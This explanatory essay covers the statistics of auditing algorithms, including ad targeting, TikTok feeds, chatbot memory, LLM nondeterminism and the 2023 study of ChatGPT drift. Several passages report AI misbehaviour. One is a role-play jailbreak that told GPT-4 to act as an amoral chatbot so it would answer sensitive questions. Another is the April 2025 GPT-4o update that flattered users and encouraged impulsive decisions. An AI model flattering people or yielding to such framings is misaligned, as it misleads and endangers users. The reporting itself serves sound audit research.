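Suppose an auditor wants to know whether visiting car websites changes the ads a browser gets. She has six browsers.

1. She picks three of them at random to visit car websites. The other three wait.
2. All six then load the same news page at the same time, and she counts the car ads in each. The browsers that visited car sites get 9, 7 and 3, and those that waited get 4, 2 and 1.
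3. She chooses a number that measures the difference between the groups. Here it is the total of the first group minus the total of the second, 19 − 7 = 12.
4. She lists all 20 ways of choosing three browsers from six, and calculates the same number for each, as if those three had visited the car sites.
5. She counts how many of the 20 give a difference of 12 or more. There are two, the actual group and the group with 9, 7 and 4.

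The p-value is the share of groupings that do at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{\text{groupings with a difference of at least 12}}{\text{all possible groupings}} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10$$

If the car websites had no effect, she would see a difference this large one time in ten, so most scientists would not accept the difference as evidence.

Tschantz and colleagues used ten browsers, which can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. They counted ads containing words such as "car", "audi" and "limo", and ran the experiment 20 times with new browsers each time. In 13 of the 20 runs, no other grouping produced as large a difference in ad counts as the real one, so p was 1/252, or about 0.004. In 18 runs it was below 0.05.

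This test works even if the browsers influence one another. If visiting car websites has no effect, each of the ten browsers would have received the same ads whichever five the auditor had picked to visit them. The ten counts already include any influence the browsers had on each other. Only the labels are random, and she knows how she assigned them, so she can calculate the result for every other possible assignment without knowing how Google chooses ads.

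Many other tests compare the observed difference with the variation that independent observations would produce. Tschantz and colleagues show that this can lead to many false positives. They repeated the experiment with both groups waiting, so there was no effect to detect. The chi-squared test, a common test that here treats each ad as independent, gave a significant result in 12 of 20 runs. The permutation tests each gave one significant result, the number expected at a 5 percent threshold.

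The same arithmetic shows a weakness of using only one duplicate account. Hannák and colleagues borrowed some of their controls from Guha, Cheng and Francis, who in 2010 compared two browsers treated identically with a third treated differently. Tschantz and colleagues approve of measuring noise this way, but point out that with three browsers the p-value cannot fall below about 0.17, however many ads each browser collects. One duplicate gives an estimate of the noise, but does not show how much the noise varies between pairs of accounts.

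A low p-value from a permutation test shows that the car websites changed the ads some browsers saw, but not which browsers were affected. If the browsers in the first group used up a limited supply of car ads, the second group would get fewer, and the test would detect this just as readily. The result also depends on the measure. When Tschantz and colleagues recorded only whether a browser had seen any car ad, instead of counting them, none of the 20 runs was significant.

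The test's result also applies only to the day of the experiment, because its probabilities come from the random choice of browsers that day and all the groupings reuse that day's answers. If Google changes its system the next morning, the p-value is still correct, but it describes a system that no longer exists. The result may not hold on other websites either. Tschantz and colleagues first tried Fox News, which also carried Google's ads, and found no effect there, so they moved to the *Times of India*. Switching websites is legitimate for showing that an effect exists somewhere, but an auditor who wants to know how common it is would have to choose the websites and times at random.

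### Repeating TikTok audits three years later

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, picks videos based on what a person has watched before. An auditor of TikTok wants to study this carry-over, so she can't wait for it to pass or treat it as noise. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes the difficulty as a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the history that produces the next recommendations. If two identical accounts happen to get different first videos, their feeds can then diverge further with each video watched.

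Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested how well findings about such a system hold up over time. They tried to reproduce two audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and took some measures from a third, by Mousavi and colleagues. All three had used automated accounts to find out what affects the feed most. Mosnar and colleagues ran their own accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the first audit.

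In each pair of accounts, one only watched videos, while the other also did something that might influence the feed, such as liking certain videos, following their creators or watching them for longer. Each account saw 250 videos in each of four sessions, which were about a day apart so that TikTok had time to react.

The team could not rerun the old audits unchanged. One study's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other study's code did not work. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages, and about one video in four was now an advertisement. In one of the original audits, the accounts had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over, so the team chose new topics such as food, pets and gaming. In some of the earlier tests, the accounts had also watched a smaller share of each video of interest than of the other videos, which the team considered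 a mistake and corrected. The work took nine person-months.

Some of the results held up. The accounts' location still had a strong effect, and about 36 percent of the videos matched the interests of accounts that had them, within the 30 to 50 percent that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported. Several others did not:

- **What matters most.** The earlier audits found that following a creator had the strongest influence, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In 2025, watching had the strongest influence and following came second.
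- **How long to watch.** Earlier, watching more than 75 percent of a video added little. In 2025, watching less than the whole video had little effect, watching it twice had slightly more, and watching it four times had a strong effect.
- **The noise floor.** Two accounts that did exactly the same things had feeds that were 35 percent similar in the first audit, but only 10 percent similar in 2025.

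The evidence that TikTok had changed its algorithm is weaker than it looks. After the audit, the team requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts, as European law allows. The record of watched videos was nearly complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most of the accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. TikTok's algorithm may never have received those likes and follows. If so, the 2025 audit could not have found that following matters most, even if it still did.

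The result about watching time may come from the corrected method rather than a change at TikTok. The drop in similarity is also uncertain, because in the location tests the team reports that accounts in the United States with the same behaviour were 25 to 38 percent similar, close to the old figure. The choice of measure strongly affected the results throughout. When the team compared all the hashtags on two videos, accounts in different countries seemed to see almost entirely different content. When one shared hashtag counted as a match, those accounts were about 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent for accounts in the same country.

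Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of the tests shortly afterwards with new accounts and found no significant differences, so chance variation between accounts is unlikely to explain the changed findings. The remaining possible explanations are changes in TikTok's algorithm, in the videos on the platform, and in the team's method, along with new European rules for large platforms that took effect between the audits. To separate the effect of the method from the others, an auditor would have to run the old and new methods on the same day, which requires old code that still works.

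TikTok also banned five of the audit's accounts before the end and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up there. The team suspects that some of the proxy servers meant to place accounts in particular countries were actually somewhere else. It is hard to be sure that an account under suspicion gets the same feed as an ordinary user.

### Chat assistants that remember earlier conversations

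ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar assistants can now store facts about a person and use them in later conversations, so carry-over can last for weeks. *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) gives an example from the center's chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph. Someone mentions money worries in passing, asks for career advice weeks later, and gets steered towards better-paid jobs without knowing why. An auditor who opens a new chat for every question avoids ordinary carry-over but not the influence of stored facts.

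Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to create such memories. They opened new ChatGPT accounts and gave one views typical of Republican voters and another views typical of Democrats, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They then asked both accounts the same eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican account, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic one.

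The auditors had little control over what ChatGPT stored. When they repeated their statements up to ten times, it saved nothing. When they discussed abortion with it at length, it saved a memory after eight messages, and then saved "I support DEI programs" at once. On the other account, 11 messages in support of gun rights produced no memory. The study had only one account for each set of views, so it cannot show how much two accounts with identical memories would have differed.

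For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the same prompts to the same models through the API, where the models had no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of answers through the API but only 35 percent in users' accounts. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because chat products also add their own instructions to the model.

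Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, using the programming interface throughout and adding only an invented user's profile or past conversations to each question. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 514 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, once for each of ten simulated users. It scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without a history. For 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer in the runs with past conversations that it had not given in ten plain runs. Part of that is noise, since ten more plain runs would also have produced some new answers.

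An auditor can get much clearer results by controlling the memory herself. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in open-source software that shows exactly what each model receives. The models answered five questions about the American midterm elections, each with a fixed set of ten articles. Hagar added a single sentence of memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", and paired each answer with one the same model gave to the same question with the articles in the same order but no memory. There were 3,000 answers in all.

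Hagar analysed the pairs with a permutation test. If the memory has no effect, either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the one with the memory. The test therefore swapped the two labels at random within each pair, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often chance would match the real result. The study also included a placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", to check whether the mere presence of a memory changes anything. The placebo had no detectable effect.

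The other memories often changed the answers. When the stored sentence said that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. When it said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited an article with a false claim or conspiracy theory rose from 24 to 54 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. This is strong evidence that one stored sentence can change an answer, but Hagar did not test the commercial apps, where memories are longer and the provider decides which ones to use.

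In those apps, an auditor cannot count on seeing or clearing the memory. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented people with personal details too unusual to guess, told the assistants these details in conversation, and later tried to retrieve them. The memory lists shown to users contained on average about 20 percent less than the assistants had stored. After the team deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details, though far fewer than before.

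If an auditor tests one persona, deletes the memory and tests another in the same account, traces of the first may affect the second. She can avoid this by opening several new accounts for each persona and assigning them at random, which also gives her the duplicates she needs to measure noise. But new accounts lack the months of conversations that shape the answers regular users get.

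## Repeating the same prompt to an unchanged language model

An auditor can avoid stored memories by sending prompts through a model's programming interface (API), where each request normally carries nothing over from earlier ones. The same prompt can still get different answers from the same model within an hour. Some of this randomness is deliberate, and some results from serving many users at once.

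### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, the logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The service draws the next token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

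Suppose the hiring model can only answer "interview" or "reject", and gives them scores of 2.2 and 0. At temperature 1, the probability of "interview" is 0.90. It rises to 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the service skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and with a fixed model and prompt it should give the same text every time.

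### From a rounding error to a different answer

An unchanged model often doesn't compute exactly the same logits for the same prompt, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Computing a logit involves a great many such sums, so its last digits depend on the order of addition, which can change between runs.

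If that order never changed, every run would make the same rounding errors and produce the same text. A common explanation is that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip. All the results were identical to the last bit. He traced the variation to batching instead:

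1. A server runs several users' requests through the model together, as a batch, to make better use of the chip. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The software chooses how to add up the numbers according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end.
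3. These are two different orders of addition, so the logits for the same prompt differ slightly.
4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding picks the other one.
5. The model continues from the new text, so every later token can change as well.

The size of the batch affects the auditor's answer, but the content of the other users' requests does not. She can neither see nor control the batch size.

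Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

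Both are true, so either would be enough for an auditor who only wanted the birthplace. But no version made up more than 7.8 percent of the runs, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. An auditor who compared whole texts would report a change in more than nine comparisons out of ten, even though the weights stayed the same.

He then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that they use the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds originally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

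### Near-ties, long answers and quiet minutes

Flips are rare at any single token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small Qwen model choose 32,640 tokens, twice with each text alone and once in batches of 32. The two solo runs matched, but batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19 percent. All 62 were among the 4.3 percent of choices where the top two scores lay within 0.05 of each other (probabilities of about 51 to 49). In a comparison of number formats on one type of chip, 320 choices flipped in bfloat16 and 45 in float16, both common 16-bit formats. None flipped in a 32-bit format, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

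A flip rate of 0.19 percent per token hardly matters for a one-word answer, but it adds up in a long one. If every token had the same independent chance of flipping, 43 percent of 300-token answers would contain at least one flip. When the researchers tested a model on school maths problems, 53.8 percent of its solutions in the batch differed in some way from those in the solo run. A hiring model that writes out its reasoning before deciding is therefore likely to be less repeatable than one that answers at once.

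An auditor can also easily measure a noise floor of zero by accident. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching made no difference to texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. An auditor who checks repeatability with prompts of one length may have picked a length at which batching happens to have no effect. Timing can also produce a false zero, because ten repeats sent in a quiet minute may all be processed at the same batch size. She should spread her repeats over the same hours as the audit.

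### How much scores and verdicts move

Commercial services show the same fluctuations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recorded the log probabilities of GPT-4.1's possible first tokens in response to the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. Each token's value fluctuated around a steady average. Besides batching, the paper points to the different machines that successive requests are likely to reach.

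This noise remains detectable at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of chip and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities therefore vary most when the model is undecided, which is when a small change can alter the applicant's result.

Many benchmarks use one language model as a judge to decide which of two answers is better. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison twice that day on the same answers. All three runs used temperature zero and a pinned version of GPT-4.1 (a dated model name that the provider says will keep referring to the same model). The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but between any two runs, the result (win, loss or tie)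 changed for an average of 21.2 percent of the prompts.

The scores stayed close because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. The verdict changed on 43 percent of the prompts that the judge had called a tie and on about 5 percent of those with a clear winner. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, only 2 to 7 percent of the outcomes changed on a rerun. This is consistent with longer answers having more chances to differ between runs, though Yorke also changed other instructions in some of these runs.

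Even a change of about one point can alter a model's position in a close ranking. One of the two models ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three runs.

The noise floor also differs greatly between models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On an earlier edition of the benchmark Yorke used, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top models in all ten runs, but the two Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. An auditor can't use a noise floor measured on another model, even one from the same company.

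Scores on small benchmarks vary more between runs than scores on large ones, because there are fewer changed answers to cancel each other out. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times with ordinary random sampling. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point, but on a test with 100 questions the average standard deviation was 3.1 points.

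Results can vary much more for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had independently had a 69 percent chance of success, the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points, so the scores varied about as much as they would have by chance. Part of the variation arose because the judge wrote new marking criteria for each run.

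Running a model on a different machine can also change its results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups. The standard deviation of accuracy reached nine points, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). By contrast, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated greedy runs changed whether an answer was correct in only 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases. Rewording the question changed it in up to 16.4 percent, so paraphrasing prompts between audit dates can add more variation than the servers do.

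### Asking for a repeatable answer

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a "seed", a number that fixes the random draw, and promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" in a guide it has since archived, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). A developer on its forum reports, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one interface and left it out of another. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes its own seed as a best effort and warns that "Determinism isn't guaranteed". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draw but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities, so a seed alone could not guarantee determinism.

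Auditors can't set the temperature of many newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own API returns an error if a request sets the temperature for a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. In the paper's own test, GPT-5.5 returned a normal answer, with no error, to a request with a temperature of 1.5 sent through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter says that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature, and the software library Griptape treats every later Opus release the same way. An auditor can therefore report in good faith that she tested a model at temperature zero when the setting had no effect.

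An auditor has more control over an open-weight model on her own hardware. *Batch Invariance* documents an optional mode in vLLM, a program for serving models, that makes answers independent of batch size. The mode is still in beta and may slow the server down. LMSYS announced similar work on SGLang, another serving program, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Microsoft's LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back when a token fails the check, so only the requests that need repeatability require the extra computation. Logital AI, a small company, advertises identical answers as a paid service.

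These tools help an auditor learn what a set of weights does, but they make a hiring company's own service repeatable only if the company or its provider turns them on.

### Eighteen flips in a hundred with nothing changed

An auditor who can't remove the noise has to calculate its effect. Suppose she asks 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model gives its usual answer to each one 90 percent of the time. Two runs agree on a question if both give the usual answer or both give the unusual one:

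$$P(\text{agree}) = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

She should therefore expect 18 of the 100 answers to flip between runs, although nothing has changed.

Suppose an update lowers the 90 percent to 85. The old and new versions agree with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so she should expect 22 flips instead of 18. That count varies by about 4 by chance, so she can learn almost nothing about the update from a single rerun.

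Comparing how often the usual answer appears works better. With 100 answers before the update and 100 after it, the typical random error in the difference is 4.7 points, nearly as large as the shift itself, and she has less than one chance in five of detecting it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of answers she needs on each side is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

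where $p_1 = 0.90$ and $p_2 = 0.85$. Asking each of the 100 questions seven times before and seven times after would be enough. A shift of 10 points would need only about 200 answers on each side, but a shift of 1 point would need about 14,700.

Exact matching uses the same answers far less efficiently. The auditor needs about 1,560 pairs of answers from before and after the update to tell a flip rate of 22 percent from one of 18, and another 1,560 pairs from a single version to measure the noise floor. No number of pairs would help on a question where the old version says "yes" half the time, because its answers match the new version's half the time whatever the new version does. If the provider switched to a model that always says "yes", the share of "yes" answers would double but the match rate would stay at 50 percent.

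Flips are more useful if she records their direction. With no change, she expects 9 of the 18 flips to go from the usual answer to the unusual one and 9 to go the other way. After the update, she expects 13.5 and 8.5, and the difference between them is the 5-point shift. In Yorke's first two runs, the split of 56 to 49 is well within what chance produces, so it isn't evidence that the judge changed.

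The figure of 18 assumes that every question is equally uncertain. If the model always gives the same answer to 80 of the questions and tosses a fair coin on the other 20, the average is still 90 percent, but only 10 answers flip. The results from Yorke and Ayyagari look more like this, with most of the flips on close calls. Even one change among the 80 steady answers is worth investigating, while a single flip among the other 20 is no evidence that the model has changed. However, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) deliberately look for near-ties in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* because, over many repeats, they are very sensitive to small changes in a model.

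A permutation test handles both kinds of question if the auditor shuffles the "before" and "after" labels separately within each question. The test assumes that, if the model hasn't changed, she could have collected any of the answers in either period. If she sends the first round at night and the second at noon, a difference in batch sizes can look like an update, so both rounds should cover the same hours. Hundreds of answers collected in one quiet minute may also be nearly identical, and the test would then overstate the evidence.

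A fairness auditor who wants to know how a model treats applicants in general cannot make up for too few questions by repeating them. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with two prompts. Repeating the runs could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23 percent, because the rest of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Two or three runs were enough to estimate the noise. Beyond that, an auditor would usually learn more by sending new CVs.

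## ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In spring 2020, Chen, Cai and colleagues sent twelve standard test sets to commercial services that transcribe speech, read emotions from faces or judge whether a review is positive. They sent the same data again a year later. Accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and test set (*Did the Model Change?*, 2021; retitled *How Did the Model Change?* in 2022). Amazon's review service improved on three test sets and got worse on a fourth. IBM's speech service became 7 points less accurate on recordings of spoken digits, partly because it now transcribed more fours as "five".

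The team recommended tracking the whole confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer given. Two versions can have the same accuracy and make opposite mistakes, which only the full table reveals. To fill it cheaply, they divide the data into groups and send each group a number of queries proportional to

$$p\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j q_j^2}$$

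where $p$ is the group's share of the data and $q_j$ is how often the service gives answer $j$ for that group. A group whose answers split evenly between two labels gets more than twice as many queries as one of the same size that splits 95 to 5. This needed up to 90 percent fewer queries than random sampling. It is also an adaptive audit, so the service has to stay the same within each round of testing.

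### Two versions under one name

Three of the four authors studied ChatGPT in 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers could also call through the API. A developer who requested "gpt-4" got whichever version OpenAI had assigned to that name. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced on 13 June that "gpt-4" would switch from the March version to a new one on 27 June.

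Developers could avoid the switch by asking for a pinned version, gpt-4-0314 for March or gpt-4-0613 for June. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of both models. Their first preprint had four tests. On visual puzzles both models improved by about two points. The other three gave much larger differences (all figures are percentages):

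| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said that a prime number is prime (500 numbers) | 97.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| Wrote code that passed the tests exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Answered a sensitive question directly (100 questions) | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

In the prime-number task, the prompt asked the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's March version wrote 821 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, the length of "[No]".

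In June, GPT-4 answered fewer of the sensitive questions, which the models were supposed to refuse, than it had in March, and its refusals shrank from over 600 characters to about 140. When the researchers put each question inside a story that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, the March version answered 78 percent of the questions and the June version 31 percent.

Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which the company denied. Several news reports took the preprint as proof that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

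### A test with only one right answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at the test data and found that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they gave the same four model versions 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. GPT-4's March version almost always called these prime as well, and its June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In the transcripts, GPT-4's March version would list all the divisors it needed to try and then state its conclusion without trying them.

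To see how much depends on the choice of numbers, suppose that a model pays no attention to the number and answers "prime" a fixed share $y$ of the time. If a share $s$ of the test numbers are prime, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,y + (1-s)(1-y)$$

Let $y$ be 97.6 percent in March and 2.4 percent in June. The same shift then produces these scores:

| Test numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
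| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 500 of each | 50% | 50% |
| Every number from 1,000 to 20,000 (11 percent are prime) | 13% | 87% |

An auditor using the first test set would report a large drop in accuracy, and one using the second would report a large gain, although neither version can tell primes from composites. A confusion matrix, which Chen and colleagues had recommended in 2021, would have exposed the problem, because a test set containing only primes leaves one of the matrix's two rows empty.

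The result for code had a similar weakness. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put a line of formatting marks before and after its program, which chat windows use to display code. The researchers pasted each answer unedited into LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests, and the marks made the program invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the formatting alone could have caused the fall from 52 to 10 percent. They also wrote that the study never checked whether the code was correct, which isn't quite right, since LeetCode accepts only programs that pass its tests.

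### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor based their objection on the difference between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that the developer does it once. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it determines which capabilities the model displays in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change a lot between versions and capabilities to change little.

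One can make this more exact. Let $B(r)$ be the share of questions a model gets right when the auditor words the prompt in way $r$. Its behaviour is $B(r)$ for the wording people actually use, while its ability is closer to

$$\max_r B(r)$$

the score with the best possible wording. Any single score is then only a lower bound on ability. If $B(r)$ falls for one wording, the maximum may not have moved, and the auditor would have to try many other wordings before she could argue that the ability had gone.

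For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need to test other prompts. If a company sends every CV to a model with the same instructions, applicants are affected by the model's behaviour $B(r)$ for those instructions, even if a better prompt exists. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software developers, whose products can break when a model's behaviour changes even if its abilities don't.

### The revised study

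Chen and colleagues revised their preprint later in 2023. They added composite numbers to the prime test, removed the formatting marks from the code before grading it again, and included new tasks. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024. The abstract no longer includes the figures of 97.6 and 2.4 percent. On the mix of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent.

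The drop was therefore real, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that every version was equally bad. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about one in twenty composites between 1,000 and 20,000 passes that filter. The revised study drew its composites at random, so most of them were easy to recognize as composite.

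The last digit is nearly enough to explain GPT-4's March score. Suppose a model calls a number composite if it ends in 5 or an even digit, and prime otherwise. It will be right about every prime in the range and about 67 percent of random composites, so it will score about 84 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. The published examples fit this. GPT-4's March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, but it called 4323 prime after wrongly stating that dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder. A few examples and a matching total don't prove that the model relied on last digits, but they suggest that it displayed a modest skill in March and none in June, when its score of 51 percent was about what it would get by always answering "composite".

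A new task gives better evidence of what changed. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The researchers asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, with and without the instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4 version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
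|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The March version could not have scored 83.6 percent by always giving the same answer, because the most common correct answer fits only about a third of the questions. It could do the task when it wrote out the steps. The June version did not follow the instruction to do so and usually answered "1". Without that instruction, the two versions scored about the same, so most of the difference came from whether the model wrote out its work. This doesn't establish that the June version had lost the ability to write out its work. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out the old capabilities.

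The revision reversed the first result for code. After the researchers removed the formatting marks, GPT-4 solved 70 percent of the 50 problems in June, up from 52 percent in March. That is a gain of nine problems, which could be partly luck. The revision did not change the figures for sensitive questions.

The published abstract attributes much of the drift to a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions, but the evidence for this is uneven. In one test, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its score fell from 99.5 percent in March to 0.5 percent in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" where the March version had written "[yes]", and the researchers counted the capital letter as a failure. They had made the same mistake with the code. A more convincing result came from telling GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", which it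 followed 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June.

### What survived

The claim that the models behaved differently under the same product name held up well, and the revision supports it by measuring how much answers varied between runs of the same version. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. Between two runs of the March version, 2.8 percent of the answers differed, and between two runs of the June version, 7.0 percent did. Between the March and June versions, 27 percent differed. GPT-4 changed even more visibly, giving an opinion on 97.6 percent of the questions in March and 22.1 percent in June.

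An overall score can hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points between March and June, from 86.6 percent to 82.1, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The June version correctly answered some questions that the March version had missed, but it also made new mistakes.

The results don't show a general decline in ability. GPT-4 got better at some tasks and worse at others, GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, and several of the largest swings came from formatting. In one test, GPT-4 had to look up facts through a program that accepted answers only in a fixed layout, and its score rose from 1.2 percent to 37.8 percent. At least some of the March failures were correct answers that the program couldn't read. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models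 Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" whether either model was getting better or worse in general. His co-author Matei Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the team wasn't alleging deliberate degradation.

The two sides could settle this much because OpenAI was still serving the March versions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could rerun the test on the same models the study had used. That would have been impossible if OpenAI had offered only the name "gpt-4". In July, OpenAI postponed the withdrawal of the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. It also conceded that new versions may get worse at some tasks and promised not to make changes that affect a pinned version's outputs. A later audit of GPT-4.1 tested that promise.

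### Five days in April 2025

ChatGPT users can't choose to stay on one version of a model. By spring 2025 the app ran mainly on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in under a year under the same name. OpenAI began rolling out another update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

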